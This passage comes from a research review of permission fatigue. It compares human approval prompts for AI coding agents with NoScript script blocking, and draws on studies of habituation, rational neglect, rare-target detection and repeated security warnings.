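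| Can the user undo the effect? | They can withdraw the permission but can't recover stolen data | They can often reverse file edits, but not a sent message or a leak |
| Who are the users? | People who chose a script blocker, and users of the Tor Browser | Mainly developers in coding tools, and a wider public in chatbots and desktop apps |

Some of these differences could make permission fatigue worse with agents. An agent in Manual mode waits for an answer to each prompt, so the user has to make more decisions as the agent does more work. Refusing also takes more effort than approving if the user has to explain what the agent should do instead, so people who are unsure may tend to approve.

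The variety of an agent's requests could reduce permission fatigue or make it worse. A command the user hasn't seen before may hold their attention better than a familiar domain name. But narrow rules cover fewer of these requests in advance, so the user sees more prompts and is more tempted to set a broad rule.

Being able to undo mistakes may encourage people to approve first and check later. This is often sensible for file edits. OpenAI advises developers to commit their work frequently so they can undo changes in small steps, and Codex by default protects the folder that holds the project's history. But a prompt to send data looks much like a prompt to run a harmless command, so people could carry the same habit over to sending data, which can't be undone.

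Developers may find an agent's requests easier to judge than NoScript users find theirs, because developers can understand many commands, while even an expert can learn little from the name of an unfamiliar advertising domain. They may also notice a mistaken approval that breaks their project sooner than they would notice a theft by a malicious script, and become more careful as a result. But NoScript users have chosen to make extra decisions for security, while people usually adopt an agent to save work and may have less patience with its questions.

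Automated review could reduce permission fatigue by removing most routine prompts. The remaining prompts would more often concern a real problem, so users would have more reason to read them. But a user who has not followed the agent's work for an hour may find it harder to judge a request when it arrives.

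## Theories of why people stop checking repeated requests

A developer who approves a harmful command may have stopped reacting to the prompt, decided reading it wasn't worth the time, or run out of patience with security tasks. They may also have looked at the command but missed the danger because nearly every earlier request was harmless. Psychologists and security researchers have studied all four explanations, mostly in settings without AI, and each suggests a different remedy.

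### Habituation

In 2009, Rankin and colleagues summarised habituation in ten points, which *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* calls the gold standard for defining it. The response to a repeated stimulus falls quickly at first and then levels off, and the decline is reversible. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* lists several of the other features: the response recovers at least partly after a pause, declines faster with each new round of repetition, and declines faster when the stimulus comes more often.

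If people habituate to approval prompts in this way, we would expect a developer to read the first prompts on Monday more carefully than the last ones on Friday, but to stop reading carefully sooner each week. We would also expect a new prompt design to help only briefly. According to *Learning in Plants*, a strong new stimulus can bring back the response to the old one, but this effect also wears off with repetition. Habituation also spreads to similar stimuli, so someone who has stopped noticing prompts for `npm test` may not notice one for a deletion command if it looks much the same. However, *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can depend on where it took place, so a person might pay attention again when the same kind of prompt appears in a different program.

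Most of this evidence concerns much simpler stimuli than a prompt, which requires the user to understand text and make a decision. *Habituation, Adaptation and Prediction Processes in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* cites work on worms, rats and sea slugs, and on people's responses to sounds and smells. It also notes that researchers have studied habituation less in adults than in children. Even if experimenters find a weaker response to repeated warnings, for example with brain imaging, they still have to show that people make worse decisions.

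### When reading a request is worth the time

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argues that people ignore security advice because the effort of following it outweighs the harm it prevents. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year. A precaution that takes more than about one second a day therefore uses more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

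In Herley's general condition, advice is worth following only if its cost is less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in the chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm. For a single permission prompt, the reduction depends on how likely the request is to be harmful and how likely the user is to see this by reading it. Reading pays when

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the request is harmful, d is the chance that reading reveals the harm, L is the loss if the request goes ahead, and c is the cost of reading.

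Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, that repairing the damage takes five hours (18,000 seconds), and that the developer needs five seconds to read a prompt. Reading might reveal the harm 80% of the time for a clear command and 10% of the time for an opaque one such as `python3 setup.py`.

| What the developer reads | q | d | Average saving (q × d × L) | Cost (c) | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
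| A clear command | 0.001 | 0.8 | 14.4 seconds | 5 seconds | Yes |
| An opaque command | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.8 seconds | 5 seconds | No |
| The script behind the opaque command | 0.001 | 0.8 | 14.4 seconds | 120 seconds | No |
| The same script, from a source the developer distrusts | 0.01 | 0.8 | 144 seconds | 120 seconds | Yes |

The opaque command is as dangerous as the clear one, but reading the prompt is no longer worth the developer's time. With these numbers, the developer should skip any prompt that would reveal a harmful request less than 28% of the time. Urging them to read more carefully would waste their time. A prompt that showed what the script does would give them a reason to read it.

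Even when reading a prompt isn't worth the time, approving it may be the wrong choice. In this example, approving without reading loses the developer 18 seconds on average, which is probably less than the trouble of refusing. But if the script could destroy a database that takes 1,000 hours to rebuild, the average loss is an hour. The developer would then do better to refuse, or to run the script in a sandbox, even if the prompt reveals little.

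Herley applies the same reasoning to reading web addresses to spot fake banking sites. At the time, an estimated 0.37% of users fell for such sites each year. If each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is 2.2 minutes per user per year, while checking addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes. Herley also found no evidence that a browser warning about a website's certificate had ever saved anybody from harm. Almost all of these warnings came from mistakes by honest sites, so a user who clicked through them was, on average, right to do so.

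Rational neglect can also make developers check less over time. A developer who at first expects many harmful requests may learn that they are rare. With a clear command and the numbers above, reading stops being worthwhile once the developer believes that fewer than one request in 2,880 is harmful.

Users may be wrong about how risky a request is. Herley's claim that they judge actual risks better than experts who dwell on the worst case is doubtful for rare and serious losses, and he admits that for many attacks nobody knows how often they succeed. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, about 61% of people who have answered 500 requests have never seen a harmful one, so their experience is the same as if there were no danger. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, found people reasoning from this kind of experience in interviews with 126 employees of an energy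 company. Half of them shared passwords to give colleagues quick access, and the researchers summarise the attitude behind such shortcuts as having done it many times when "nothing bad happened".

The person who approves a request without reading it may also not be the one harmed by a mistake. Herley notes that banks repaid most of what criminals stole from customers' accounts, which left customers little reason to take precautions. Similarly, a developer who approves the deletion of shared files might lose one hour while colleagues lose fifty between them. If the command is clear and one in 1,000 such commands is harmful, reading it takes the developer 5 seconds and saves the developer about 3 seconds on average, but saves the whole group 147 seconds.

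### A limited willingness to comply

The cost rule treats each request separately, but people may also react to the total burden. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the costs and benefits to themselves and to the company. The researchers conclude that employees' willingness to comply is limited and that managers should treat it like a financial budget. Sasse writes in a set of slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, that perceived load accumulates from one task to the next and that perceived effort matters more than the effort an observer would measure.

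If people have limited willingness to check security requests, a developer may skip an agent's prompt that is worth reading because forty others came before it. Passwords, login codes and compulsory training could also use up that willingness.

Sasse, Steves and colleagues (2014), in *The Great Authentication Fatigue*, asked 23 US government employees to record every login for a day. They logged in 23 times each on average, and about 9% of attempts went wrong. Several were surprised that the number wasn't higher, which fits the idea that the burden felt larger than it was. Many had reorganised their work to avoid logging in. They saved up tasks that needed the same system, checked email less often from home, or refused a work laptop because it would mean more logins. A developer tired of an AI agent's prompts might likewise set a broad rule to reduce their number, but still read the ones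 that appear.

People can take security shortcuts while aware of the risk. Kirlappos and colleagues surveyed 1,256 employees. In one scenario, a group had to share files before a deadline, but some members lacked access and getting it would take about a week. The most popular choice, at 32.6%, was to email the restricted archive to everyone in the group. The same people rated this four out of five for severity. Rational neglect can explain their answers more easily than habituation can, because they had noticed the danger but saw a missed deadline as a certain loss and a security breach as only a possible one.

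These studies rely on people's reports of their own behaviour and concern company policies more than prompts. The budget is also hard to measure. If researchers conclude that it has run out whenever someone stops complying, the theory can explain any result. Researchers could test the theory better by giving some people unrelated security chores before a series of prompts and checking whether they read the prompts less carefully than people who weren't given the chores.

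### Hit rates, false alarms and approval rates

Researchers can't tell careful decisions from careless ones by the approval rate. Suppose two reviewers each answer the same 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and both approve 93%. The first refuses all 10 harmful requests and 60 harmless ones. The second refuses 70 requests at random, which on average include 0.7 harmful ones.

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of harmful requests they refuse, and their false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests they refuse.

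| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 10 of 10 | 0.7 of 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 60 of 990 | 69.3 of 990 |
| Hit rate | 100% | 7% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.1% | 7% |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |

The two rates are equal for any reviewer whose answers don't depend on the requests, including the random reviewer. The careful reviewer's two rates are far apart.

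Changes in the approval rate can mislead too, because the rate can rise more when a reviewer improves than when they stop catching harmful requests. If the careful reviewer learns to recognise 50 of the 60 harmless requests they had been refusing, and still catches every harmful one, their approval rate rises to 98%. If they instead start approving all 10 harmful requests and keep refusing the same 60 harmless ones, it rises only to 94%.

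To calculate a hit rate, researchers need to know which requests were harmful and have enough of them. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, the random reviewer would catch none about half the time and occasionally two or three. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting harmful requests.

### Overlooking rare dangers

People can also look at a request and still miss what is wrong with it. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people searching pictures for a target miss it more often when it rarely appears. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), making targets rarer has been enough to raise the share missed in such experiments from 10% to 30–40%.

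One explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare, which lowers both their hit rate and their false-alarm rate. Suppose a reviewer at first catches 90% of harmful requests with 10% false alarms, and later 70% with 2% false alarms. Psychologists measure discrimination as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Here d′ is about 2.6 both times. The reviewer can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, but has become more reluctant to refuse and so lets through three times as many harmful ones.

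Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The shift in reluctance was larger when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be an overestimate.

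Developers get incomplete feedback of this sort. When a command they approved works, the approval immediately seems right, but they may never learn that another command leaked a password. This could make them even more inclined to approve.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) suggest a different cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Their 60 participants each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After one in four searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses. Participants received no feedback, so the result may not hold where feedback makes people more reluctant to report a target.

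Trying harder may not be enough to stop people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve detection, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. Incentives make some difference. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

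Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues analysed used targets that appeared 2–5% of the time. Harmful agent requests may be much rarer, and results from a game in which players look for illegal items suggest that people could be far worse at detecting them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

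Approving agent actions also differs from searching for a T, because a developer has no fixed target to look for. Whether a command is harmful can depend on the agent's task.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations lead to different predictions about what would restore careful checking:

| | Rest | Novelty | Fewer prompts | More frequent real dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention partly recovers | Helps until the change becomes familiar | Attention declines more slowly | Little effect if harmful requests look like the rest |
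| Rational neglect | No effect | Helps only if the new prompt reveals more | Helps only if a larger share of the remaining requests is harmful | People read more, once they know |
| Limited willingness | Helps if willingness recovers | Little effect, or more effort for the user | Helps, as would fewer passwords | Helps if people see more benefit in checking |
| Missed rare targets | Helps if the cause is mind wandering | Little effect | Helps only if a larger share of the remaining requests is harmful | Fewer misses but more false alarms |

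An experiment could separate some of these theories by removing half of the prompts at random, which would keep the share of harmful requests the same. People should then become more careful if the cause is habituation or limited willingness, but not if it is rational neglect or rarity. A second experiment could keep the number of prompts constant and replace some harmless requests with harmful ones, which should make people more careful if the cause is rational neglect or rarity. However, more than one cause may operate at once, and a person who has stopped noticing prompts can't weigh whether they are worth reading.

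Automated review reduces the number of prompts, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily more likely to be harmful. Suppose a model reviews the 1,000 requests from the earlier example. It approves 900 of the harmless ones and blocks 9 of the 10 harmful ones, which leaves 91 for the user. One of these is harmful, or 1.1%, compared with 1% before. The user sees far fewer prompts, which should help with habituation and limited willingness, but has little more reason to expect any one of them to be harmful.

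## What people do when script blocking breaks a page

Under NoScript's strict setting, the user must decide what to do each time a page they want doesn't work without its scripts. Two large measurements give very different impressions of how often that happens. Blocking all scripts damaged about two thirds of websites in one measurement but left about two thirds of pages usable in the other.

### How often pages break

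Amjad, Shafiq and Gulzar (2023), in *Blocking JavaScript Without Breaking the Web*, loaded the landing pages of 100,000 websites drawn at random from a list of the million most popular. They recorded each page's requests and used the lists behind common ad blockers to label each request as tracking or functional. Then they loaded the pages again with all scripts blocked. In total, tracking requests fell by 77% and functional requests by 24%.

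The average page lost 65% of its functional requests, much more than the second figure suggests, presumably because pages that make many requests kept a larger share of them. Pages also tended towards extremes, with 57% losing either less than a tenth or more than nine tenths of both kinds of request. Amjad and colleagues conclude that 66% of pages broke significantly, though they don't state how much a page had to lose to count.

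Fouquet, Laperdrix and Rouvoy (2023), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for broken parts of pages instead of missing requests. In March 2021 they opened 6,384 pages from popular websites in two copies of Firefox, one with JavaScript switched off. Their software checked for images that hadn't loaded, forms that couldn't be sent, menus that wouldn't open and overlays that hid the text. Without JavaScript, everything it checked worked on 43% of pages. Everything it checked in the main section worked on 67%, so a reader who came for the article or the product description could probably use the page.

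| | Amjad and colleagues | Fouquet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | Landing pages of 100,000 sites | 6,384 landing and inner pages of popular sites |
| Method of blocking | A Chrome extension stopped scripts from loading | Firefox ran no JavaScript |
| Sign of breakage | Missing functional requests and page elements | Elements that can't work without JavaScript |
| Result | 66% of pages significantly broken | 57% with something broken, 33% with something broken in the main section |

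The two results for whole pages, 66% and 57%, are fairly close. Most of the apparent conflict comes from the 67% figure, where a broken navigation menu doesn't count as long as the reader can use the main content.

The method Amjad and colleagues used can also overstate breakage, because it counts a missing request as lost function even if the request would only have fetched decoration. Their extension left JavaScript switched on, so the fallback content that some sites provide for browsers without it probably didn't appear. Fouquet and colleagues can miss breakage, because the software they used can't detect every control that needs a script, or content that a script would have added later. As a check, one of them compared screenshots from a sample of pages and estimated that at least half of all pages lost no substantial information.

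Neither sample matches the pages one person reads. Fouquet and colleagues point out that YouTube, Twitter and Instagram are largely unusable without JavaScript. Many people open those sites every day, but they only need to allow each one once if they make the permission permanent. Shops cause more trouble than blogs, with an average of 25.5 interactive elements in the main section compared with 8.5 for blogs.

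If a NoScript user opened 20 unfamiliar pages in a day and they broke at the rates in the table, roughly 7 to 13 would need attention. Some would require several decisions, because the average page in a second crawl by Fouquet and colleagues requested 17 third-party scripts as well as 7 of its own.

Blocking scripts also has noticeable benefits. The median page load time fell from 3.2 seconds to 1.6, cookie banners usually disappeared, and tracking requests fell by 85% on average. Still, Fouquet and colleagues found it hard to recommend browsing without JavaScript everywhere, and they note that tools such as NoScript require technical knowledge and manual work on each site.

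### Scripts that nobody can sort by source

Some scripts both track the user and provide functions the user wants. Amjad and colleagues counted each script's tracking and functional requests, and called the script mixed unless one kind outnumbered the other more than a hundredfold. On intuit.com, for example, one script made 132 tracking requests and 160 functional ones. Of the 256,000 scripts they found in 2022, 14.6% were mixed, up from 12.8% a year earlier.

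On the sports website livescore.com, a script from the site's own address fills in the match statistics, but it also contacts an advertising service and sends tracking cookies back to livescore.com. NoScript's rules can't separate these functions, so anyone who wants the statistics has to allow livescore.com. However carefully users read NoScript's list, no choice about the other sources in it will stop those cookies.

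Two testers also inspected 383 of the websites by eye, under a milder policy than NoScript's that blocked tracking and mixed scripts and allowed all others. They found major faults, such as a missing navigation bar or a crash, on 118 sites. When the researchers disabled only the pieces of code that did the tracking, the number fell to 29. This requires finding those pieces first, which a user can't do from a list of domain names.

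### What NoScript users told interviewers

In 2019, Simply Secure, a design organisation now called Superbloom, studied how people cope with broken pages before proposing a new interface for NoScript. Its designers write that they held five interviews in early May, but they list two novices, two experienced users and two security trainers, and elsewhere mention six people. They didn't interview Tor Browser users.

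The experienced users usually opened a page, looked at what was broken, temporarily allowed the site's own scripts and reloaded. Then they examined the other sources and allowed them selectively until the page did what they needed. Few people always did this. According to Superbloom, most gave up after one or two attempts and either allowed everything temporarily or closed the tab. One said that after a second failed try, "I'll just turn NoScript off."

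These ways of giving up have opposite effects on security. Closing the tab loses the page but runs none of the blocked code, while allowing everything runs scripts from every source on the list, including those the user would have refused if they had kept going. Superbloom doesn't report how often people did each. There were only five or six interviewees, so "most" means a handful of people, and they described their habits from memory.

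This behaviour looks more like rational neglect or limited patience than habituation. The users noticed the problem, tried to solve it, and then decided another attempt wasn't worth the effort. A habituated user would be more likely to allow everything at once without looking at the list.

The interviews also suggest why people lose patience with script blocking. They credited the website for using JavaScript sensibly when a page worked, but blamed NoScript when it broke. They could see the problems that blocking caused, but not any attacks it had prevented.

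Other mistakes left users poorly protected from the beginning, so they aren't evidence of permission fatigue. The CUSTOM level has checkboxes for allowing capabilities, but users consistently thought that ticking them blocked those capabilities. Someone who ticked `script` to keep scripts out would have let them in. The double negative "disable restrictions" also confused people, and novices thought a padlock that shows whether a connection is encrypted meant that NoScript trusted the site. Novices asked how they could know whether a domain was a tracker, and some expected NoScript to decide for them.

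One participant said, "I always pause before I [allow] a script", and described asking what the script was and whether it deserved trust. This person said that NoScript "makes me think about the websites I visit". Many users found the list of scripts useful in itself and trusted a site less if it loaded a lot of apparent trackers. In Maone's *Testers Wanted*, a 2019 thread on NoScript's forum about the redesign, another user wrote that they never allow everything, only the minimum permissions a site needs. They complained that they had to open every domain's entry to see what it had requested.

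So prompts can keep some people thinking, by their own account. But these people care enough about security to keep using a demanding tool, and they may be describing their most careful behavior rather than their usual behavior. Superbloom took their accounts as a reason to preserve the friction, and advised Maone to design for committed users rather than turn NoScript into a blocker that works silently for everyone.

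### What changed after the study

Superbloom made five recommendations:

1. Make it easier to see a page's scripts and adjust their permissions.
2. Describe the current state clearly, with "block" and "allow" in place of "untrusted" and "trusted".
3. Supply better default settings and explain them.
4. Redesign the dated interface.
5. Let users save different permissions for the same source on different sites.

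Maone adopted the fifth as contextual policies. He then spent 320 hours on usability and accessibility between February and September 2022, according to NoScript (2022), a log of his work. The November 2025 welcome page, where users choose how strict NoScript should be, partly addresses the third. One interviewee had wanted NoScript to "take a stand and prescribe settings" for people who didn't want to adjust it constantly, and the new Easier setting suits them.

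He didn't adopt the wording change. The trust levels are still called TRUSTED and UNTRUSTED, although experienced users had explained that they sometimes need to allow a source they don't trust. The button that turns off all restrictions still has the word "dangerous" on it, which baffled novices who had been browsing without NoScript minutes before.

Another proposal could have made the shortcut safer. In the forum thread, Maone described a planned command for "affiliated scripts", which would allow a website and its helper domains together, such as facebook.com and fbcdn.net. Users could edit these groups, and popular sites would come with ready-made ones. An impatient user could then have repaired the page with one click without allowing advertisers' scripts. NoScript's current guide doesn't list such a command, and the quickest way it gives to repair a whole page is still to temporarily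 trust everything on the page.

Superbloom tested its designs only as prototypes, with experienced users, so its results don't show whether the later changes made anyone persist beyond the second attempt.

### Complaints and recollections about ten blocking tools

Nisenoff, Borem and colleagues (2023) studied many more people in *Defining “Broken”*, though few of them used NoScript. They read 18,932 discussion threads about ten tools, including AdBlock, uBlock Origin and NoScript, from browser extension stores and from GitHub, where users report faults to developers. From the stores, they kept only reviews with three stars or fewer, because they expected unhappy users to mention broken pages more often.

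NoScript accounts for 364 of the threads, or about 2%. Broken pages came up in 38% of its 21 Chrome reviews, 16% of its 150 Firefox reviews and 31% of its 193 GitHub reports, or roughly 92 threads in all. For uBlock Origin, which blocks far less by default, the share was 36% on Firefox and 62% on GitHub. NoScript's lower shares don't show that it breaks fewer pages, because its users may expect breakage and complain about other things, such as the unfamiliar interface of the rewritten version, which had caused a backlash.

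The researchers also recorded what people did about broken pages, but didn't separate these results by tool. They then surveyed 95 people, asking 46 about browser extensions and 49 about blocking features built into their browsers. Most of the second group had also used at least one of the ten extensions. In the extension group, 42 of the 46 remembered a tool breaking a page.

| Response | Threads that mention a fix (about 2,650) | People in the extension group who recalled breakage (42) |
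|---|---|---|
| Turned the tool off entirely | 45% | 19% |
| Uninstalled it | 33% | 17% |
| Turned it off for one site or page | 7% | 69% |
| Changed what it blocks | 27% | 21% |
| Reloaded the page | 3% | 69% |

People could give more than one response. The two columns differ so much partly because they cover different groups of people. Someone who writes a one-star review has often just uninstalled the tool, and has no reason to mention that they first reloaded the page. Many reviewers also wrote that they had "disabled" a tool without saying whether they meant everywhere or on one site. The survey is probably a better guide to ordinary behaviour, but it is small and relies on memory.

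In the survey, more than three times as many people had turned the tool off for a whole site as had changed what it blocked. Nisenoff and colleagues note that turning it off lets in all of the site's trackers, while changing what it blocks can let in just what the page needs. The NoScript users who allowed everything on a page made a similar choice. Turning protection off takes a click or two and nearly always works, whereas finding the right exception takes knowledge and several attempts.

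People try harder to fix a broken page when they have more to lose. In the extension group, 83% said they would try to fix their main streaming service if it didn't load, and 80% would try to fix a broken login at their bank. Only 22% would try to fix a missing image on a news site. People are thus quite willing to loosen protection at a bank, where a malicious script could do the most damage. This may be reasonable if they allow only the bank's own domain, which is one of the easier ones to trust.

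Asked hypothetically, about half of the extension group said they would probably abandon the tool if they couldn't fix a page. But many participants had kept their extensions after breakage, saying that breakage was rare, that they could usually fix it, or that they still wanted what the tool did.

One reviewer of Privacy Badger, which blocks trackers, weighed time against benefit much as Herley does. The extension caused websites to show picture puzzles that visitors had to solve to prove they were human. The reviewer estimated that these took 5 to 10 minutes a day, or 30 to 60 hours a year, and doubted that the extra privacy was worth it.

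### Why the Tor Browser allows scripts

The Tor Project includes NoScript in Tor Browser but configures it to allow JavaScript by default. It explains that many websites don't work without JavaScript and that most users would give up on Tor entirely if it were off. An earlier version of this explanation, in *Answer some FAQs about JavaScript in TBB* (2012), adds that users wouldn't know how to allow a website to run scripts, or even that doing so might fix the site. This is the developers' judgement, and they give no figures for how many people would leave.

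They had a second reason, which doesn't apply to most NoScript users. Tor protects people partly by making them look alike. The 2012 text advises even experts to leave JavaScript on if they can. Although blocking scripts can make a user safer from attack, websites and whoever runs the last computer that relays the user's traffic can easily tell the few who switch JavaScript off from everyone else.

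NoScript does more in the Tor Browser than block scripts. Lunar (2013) explains in *Javascript vs privacy?*, a message from a Tor Project address to one of the project's mailing lists, that even with JavaScript allowed everywhere, the extension protected users against cross-site scripting and clickjacking, in which a page tricks people into clicking something hidden. Tails' *iceweasel addon*, a page from the makers of an operating system built around Tor, quotes the Tor developer Mike Perry as writing that Tor provided NoScript mostly for features other than its script filter, such as blocking media and plugins until the user clicks on them.

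The Tor Browser offers three security levels for the whole browser instead of asking about each source. According to the Tor Project's *Adjusting security levels in Tor Browser to balance privacy and usability*, the default level, Standard, leaves every website feature on. Safer disables JavaScript on sites without an encrypted connection, and Safest disables it by default on all sites. Release notes on Mozilla's add-on site show that, in the Tor Browser, Maone hid NoScript's own choice between strict and easier settings.

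At the Standard level, NoScript doesn't block scripts by default. Users have no decisions to make about scripts, so they can't tire of making them, but a malicious script can run on the first visit. At Safest, pages break as they do under NoScript's strict setting, and changing the level requires a restart. Someone who lowers the level to Standard to fix one page also turns scripts on everywhere else.

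The Tor Project expected people to give up and removed the decision in advance, while Superbloom's interviewees and many of the reviewers gave up on their own. None of these sources measures whether NoScript users pay less attention as they make more decisions. Superbloom interviewed both novices and experienced users, but the experienced users had chosen to keep NoScript, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The reviews and the survey don't record how many decisions each person had already made.

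## Laboratory experiments on repeated security warnings

Because experimenters choose how many warnings each participant sees, they can separate the effect of repeated decisions from differences between people, which the NoScript interviews couldn't do. They have found that attention to a repeated warning falls within a few showings. Some have also found that people then miss dangers they would have caught at first, though most of these dangers were artificial.

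### Brain scans and eye movements

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, which changes when part of the brain becomes more active. When people see an image again, the areas that process vision usually respond less. Neuroscientists call this repetition suppression and take it as a sign of habituation. Eye tracking provides a second sign, because people make fewer fixations (short pauses in which the eyes rest on one spot) when an image is familiar. Both methods measure people's attention but not their decisions.

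Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, used fMRI to observe habituation to security warnings as it developed. According to Techworks' *MRI shows our brain shuts down when we see security warnings*, they scanned 25 people recruited from a university, each of whom viewed 560 images. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes the abstract's description of a "dramatic drop" in the brain's visual processing centres after only the second exposure. The researchers tracked mouse movements in a second experiment. In both experiments, people habituated less to a warning that changed its appearance than to a conventional one.

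Some of the same researchers then ran a five-day experiment. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned 15 young adults for half an hour at the same time each day. Participants saw 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 whose appearance changed, each four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Every image stayed on the screen for three seconds, and participants rated how severe each warning was. They also saw 20 new pictures of software each day, so that the researchers could tell habituation from tiredness.

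Activity in the visual areas fell over the four daily showings. The average number of fixations on a warning fell about 19%, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. The time participants spent fixating fell less, from 2.3 seconds to 2.1. These declines are statistically clear but modest, perhaps because participants couldn't dismiss a warning early and had to rate each one. A developer who can clear a prompt with one key can more easily stop looking at it.

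Attention partly recovered overnight. People made 0.37 more fixations on the first showing of a warning than on its last showing the day before. In the researchers' model, each repetition within a day reduced fixations by about 0.25, so they fell by roughly 0.76 between the first and fourth showings and recovered about half of that by the next day. The brain scans also showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but not on the fifth.

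Habituation theory predicts that recovery shrinks over successive days, but the evidence for this is weak. Vance and colleagues report a shrinking recovery in the eye-tracking data, but their test statistic is borderline and the brain scans did not confirm it.

### Three weeks of app permissions

To find out whether people also make worse decisions, Vance and colleagues built an app store and asked students to use it on their own Android phones. Every weekday for three weeks, the students chose, installed and ranked three of ten apps in a new category. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting the user's photos or recording sound at any time, and tested them on the list before they began. They also said that the store belonged to somebody else,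 and that students who reviewed too many dangerous apps might lose their course credit.

The researchers analysed 102 students, after dropping 32 who didn't take part beyond the first seven days. These students saw an average of 4.7 warnings per weekday, far fewer than in the scanner. Among those whose warnings always looked the same, the share of risky apps rejected fell from 87% to 55% over the three weeks.

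This is good evidence of decay because each decision had a known right answer and the researchers followed the same people from their first warnings to their last. The result can't be explained by risky requests being rare, since about 37% of the warnings contained a risky permission, and the students still accepted more of them over time. The students also lost little by rejecting an app, since they could choose another from the list.

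Students' odds of rejecting a risky app were about 2.2 times as high when the warning came after a day or more without one, although this estimate is highly uncertain.

The researchers don't report how often students rejected safe apps, so it isn't clear whether the students got worse at telling safe apps from unsafe ones or only became more reluctant to reject any app.

No student was harmed by installing a risky app. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have learned that nothing bad happened, which would be rational neglect and not habituation. Against this, the researchers point to students whose warnings kept changing in appearance. These students also came to no harm, but their rejection rate fell only from 87% to 76%. A new background colour doesn't make an app more dangerous, so if the students had only been learning about the risk, the rejection rates of both groups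 should have fallen equally. This kind of learning could still explain the smaller decline in the second group.

### Dialogs that change form

In the scanner experiment, the changing warnings gained a symbol, turned red, jiggled or zoomed in. Fixations on them fell by about 0.2 with each repetition within a day, compared with 0.3 for the fixed warnings. Fixations on the changing warnings didn't recover any better overnight.

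The app store used 16 variations, half of them animated, and gave each student a different set of four every four days. By the end, the share of risky apps rejected was 21 percentage points higher among students with changing warnings than among the others. The benefit lasted three weeks, but it required a steady supply of new designs, and performance still declined. These students saw about 71 prompts in three weeks, and a developer may see more than that in one afternoon.

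In 2007, Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón ran a laboratory test of security warnings whose answer buttons moved to random positions. According to a summary by Vance and colleagues, people in risky situations ignored these warnings less often than conventional ones. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón credited reduced habituation, but they inferred this from behaviour and did not measure attention.

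They also tried dialogs that told people others could read their answers. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) note in *Replication* that these dialogs resisted habituation in the laboratory, but consider them unrealistic in much of everyday internet use because auditing the answers takes so much work. An audit gives people a reason to answer carefully, since someone may ask about the answer later, while a moving button only prevents them from clicking the usual spot without looking.

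### Forcing people to look at the decisive text

Users can notice a dialog but miss the part that matters. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several ways to draw attention to one important line of text. One design highlighted the line in yellow and black, like a road sign. Others blocked the approve button until the user completed an action, such as moving the mouse pointer across the line ("swipe") or typing out its text ("type").

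In the first experiment, online workers thought they were being paid to review games. The third game's website showed a notice that it needed Microsoft's Silverlight plugin, and 2,277 workers reached what looked like a Windows installation dialog. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some workers and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with zeros in place of two letters, for others. Each person saw only one dialog.

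In a separate experiment, 872 workers spent up to five minutes answering the same dialog as many times as they could. At first only the "yes" button worked, and the line of text showed how many dialogs they had dismissed. After 150 seconds, or after 22 dialogs in two of the conditions, the "no" button became active and the line changed to an instruction to press it to finish early with full pay. The researchers counted how many workers pressed it the first time the new text appeared.

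The table combines results for four of the designs. The d′ values are calculated from the installation rates as if each group were a single reviewer.

| Design | Installed from the fake publisher | Installed from the real publisher | Discrimination (d′) | Noticed the new instruction after many repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 61% | 63% | 0.1 | 14% |
| Yellow highlight | 39% | 65% | 0.6 | 15% |
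| Swipe | 36% | 56% | 0.5 | 58% |
| Type | 32% | 60% | 0.7 | 73% |

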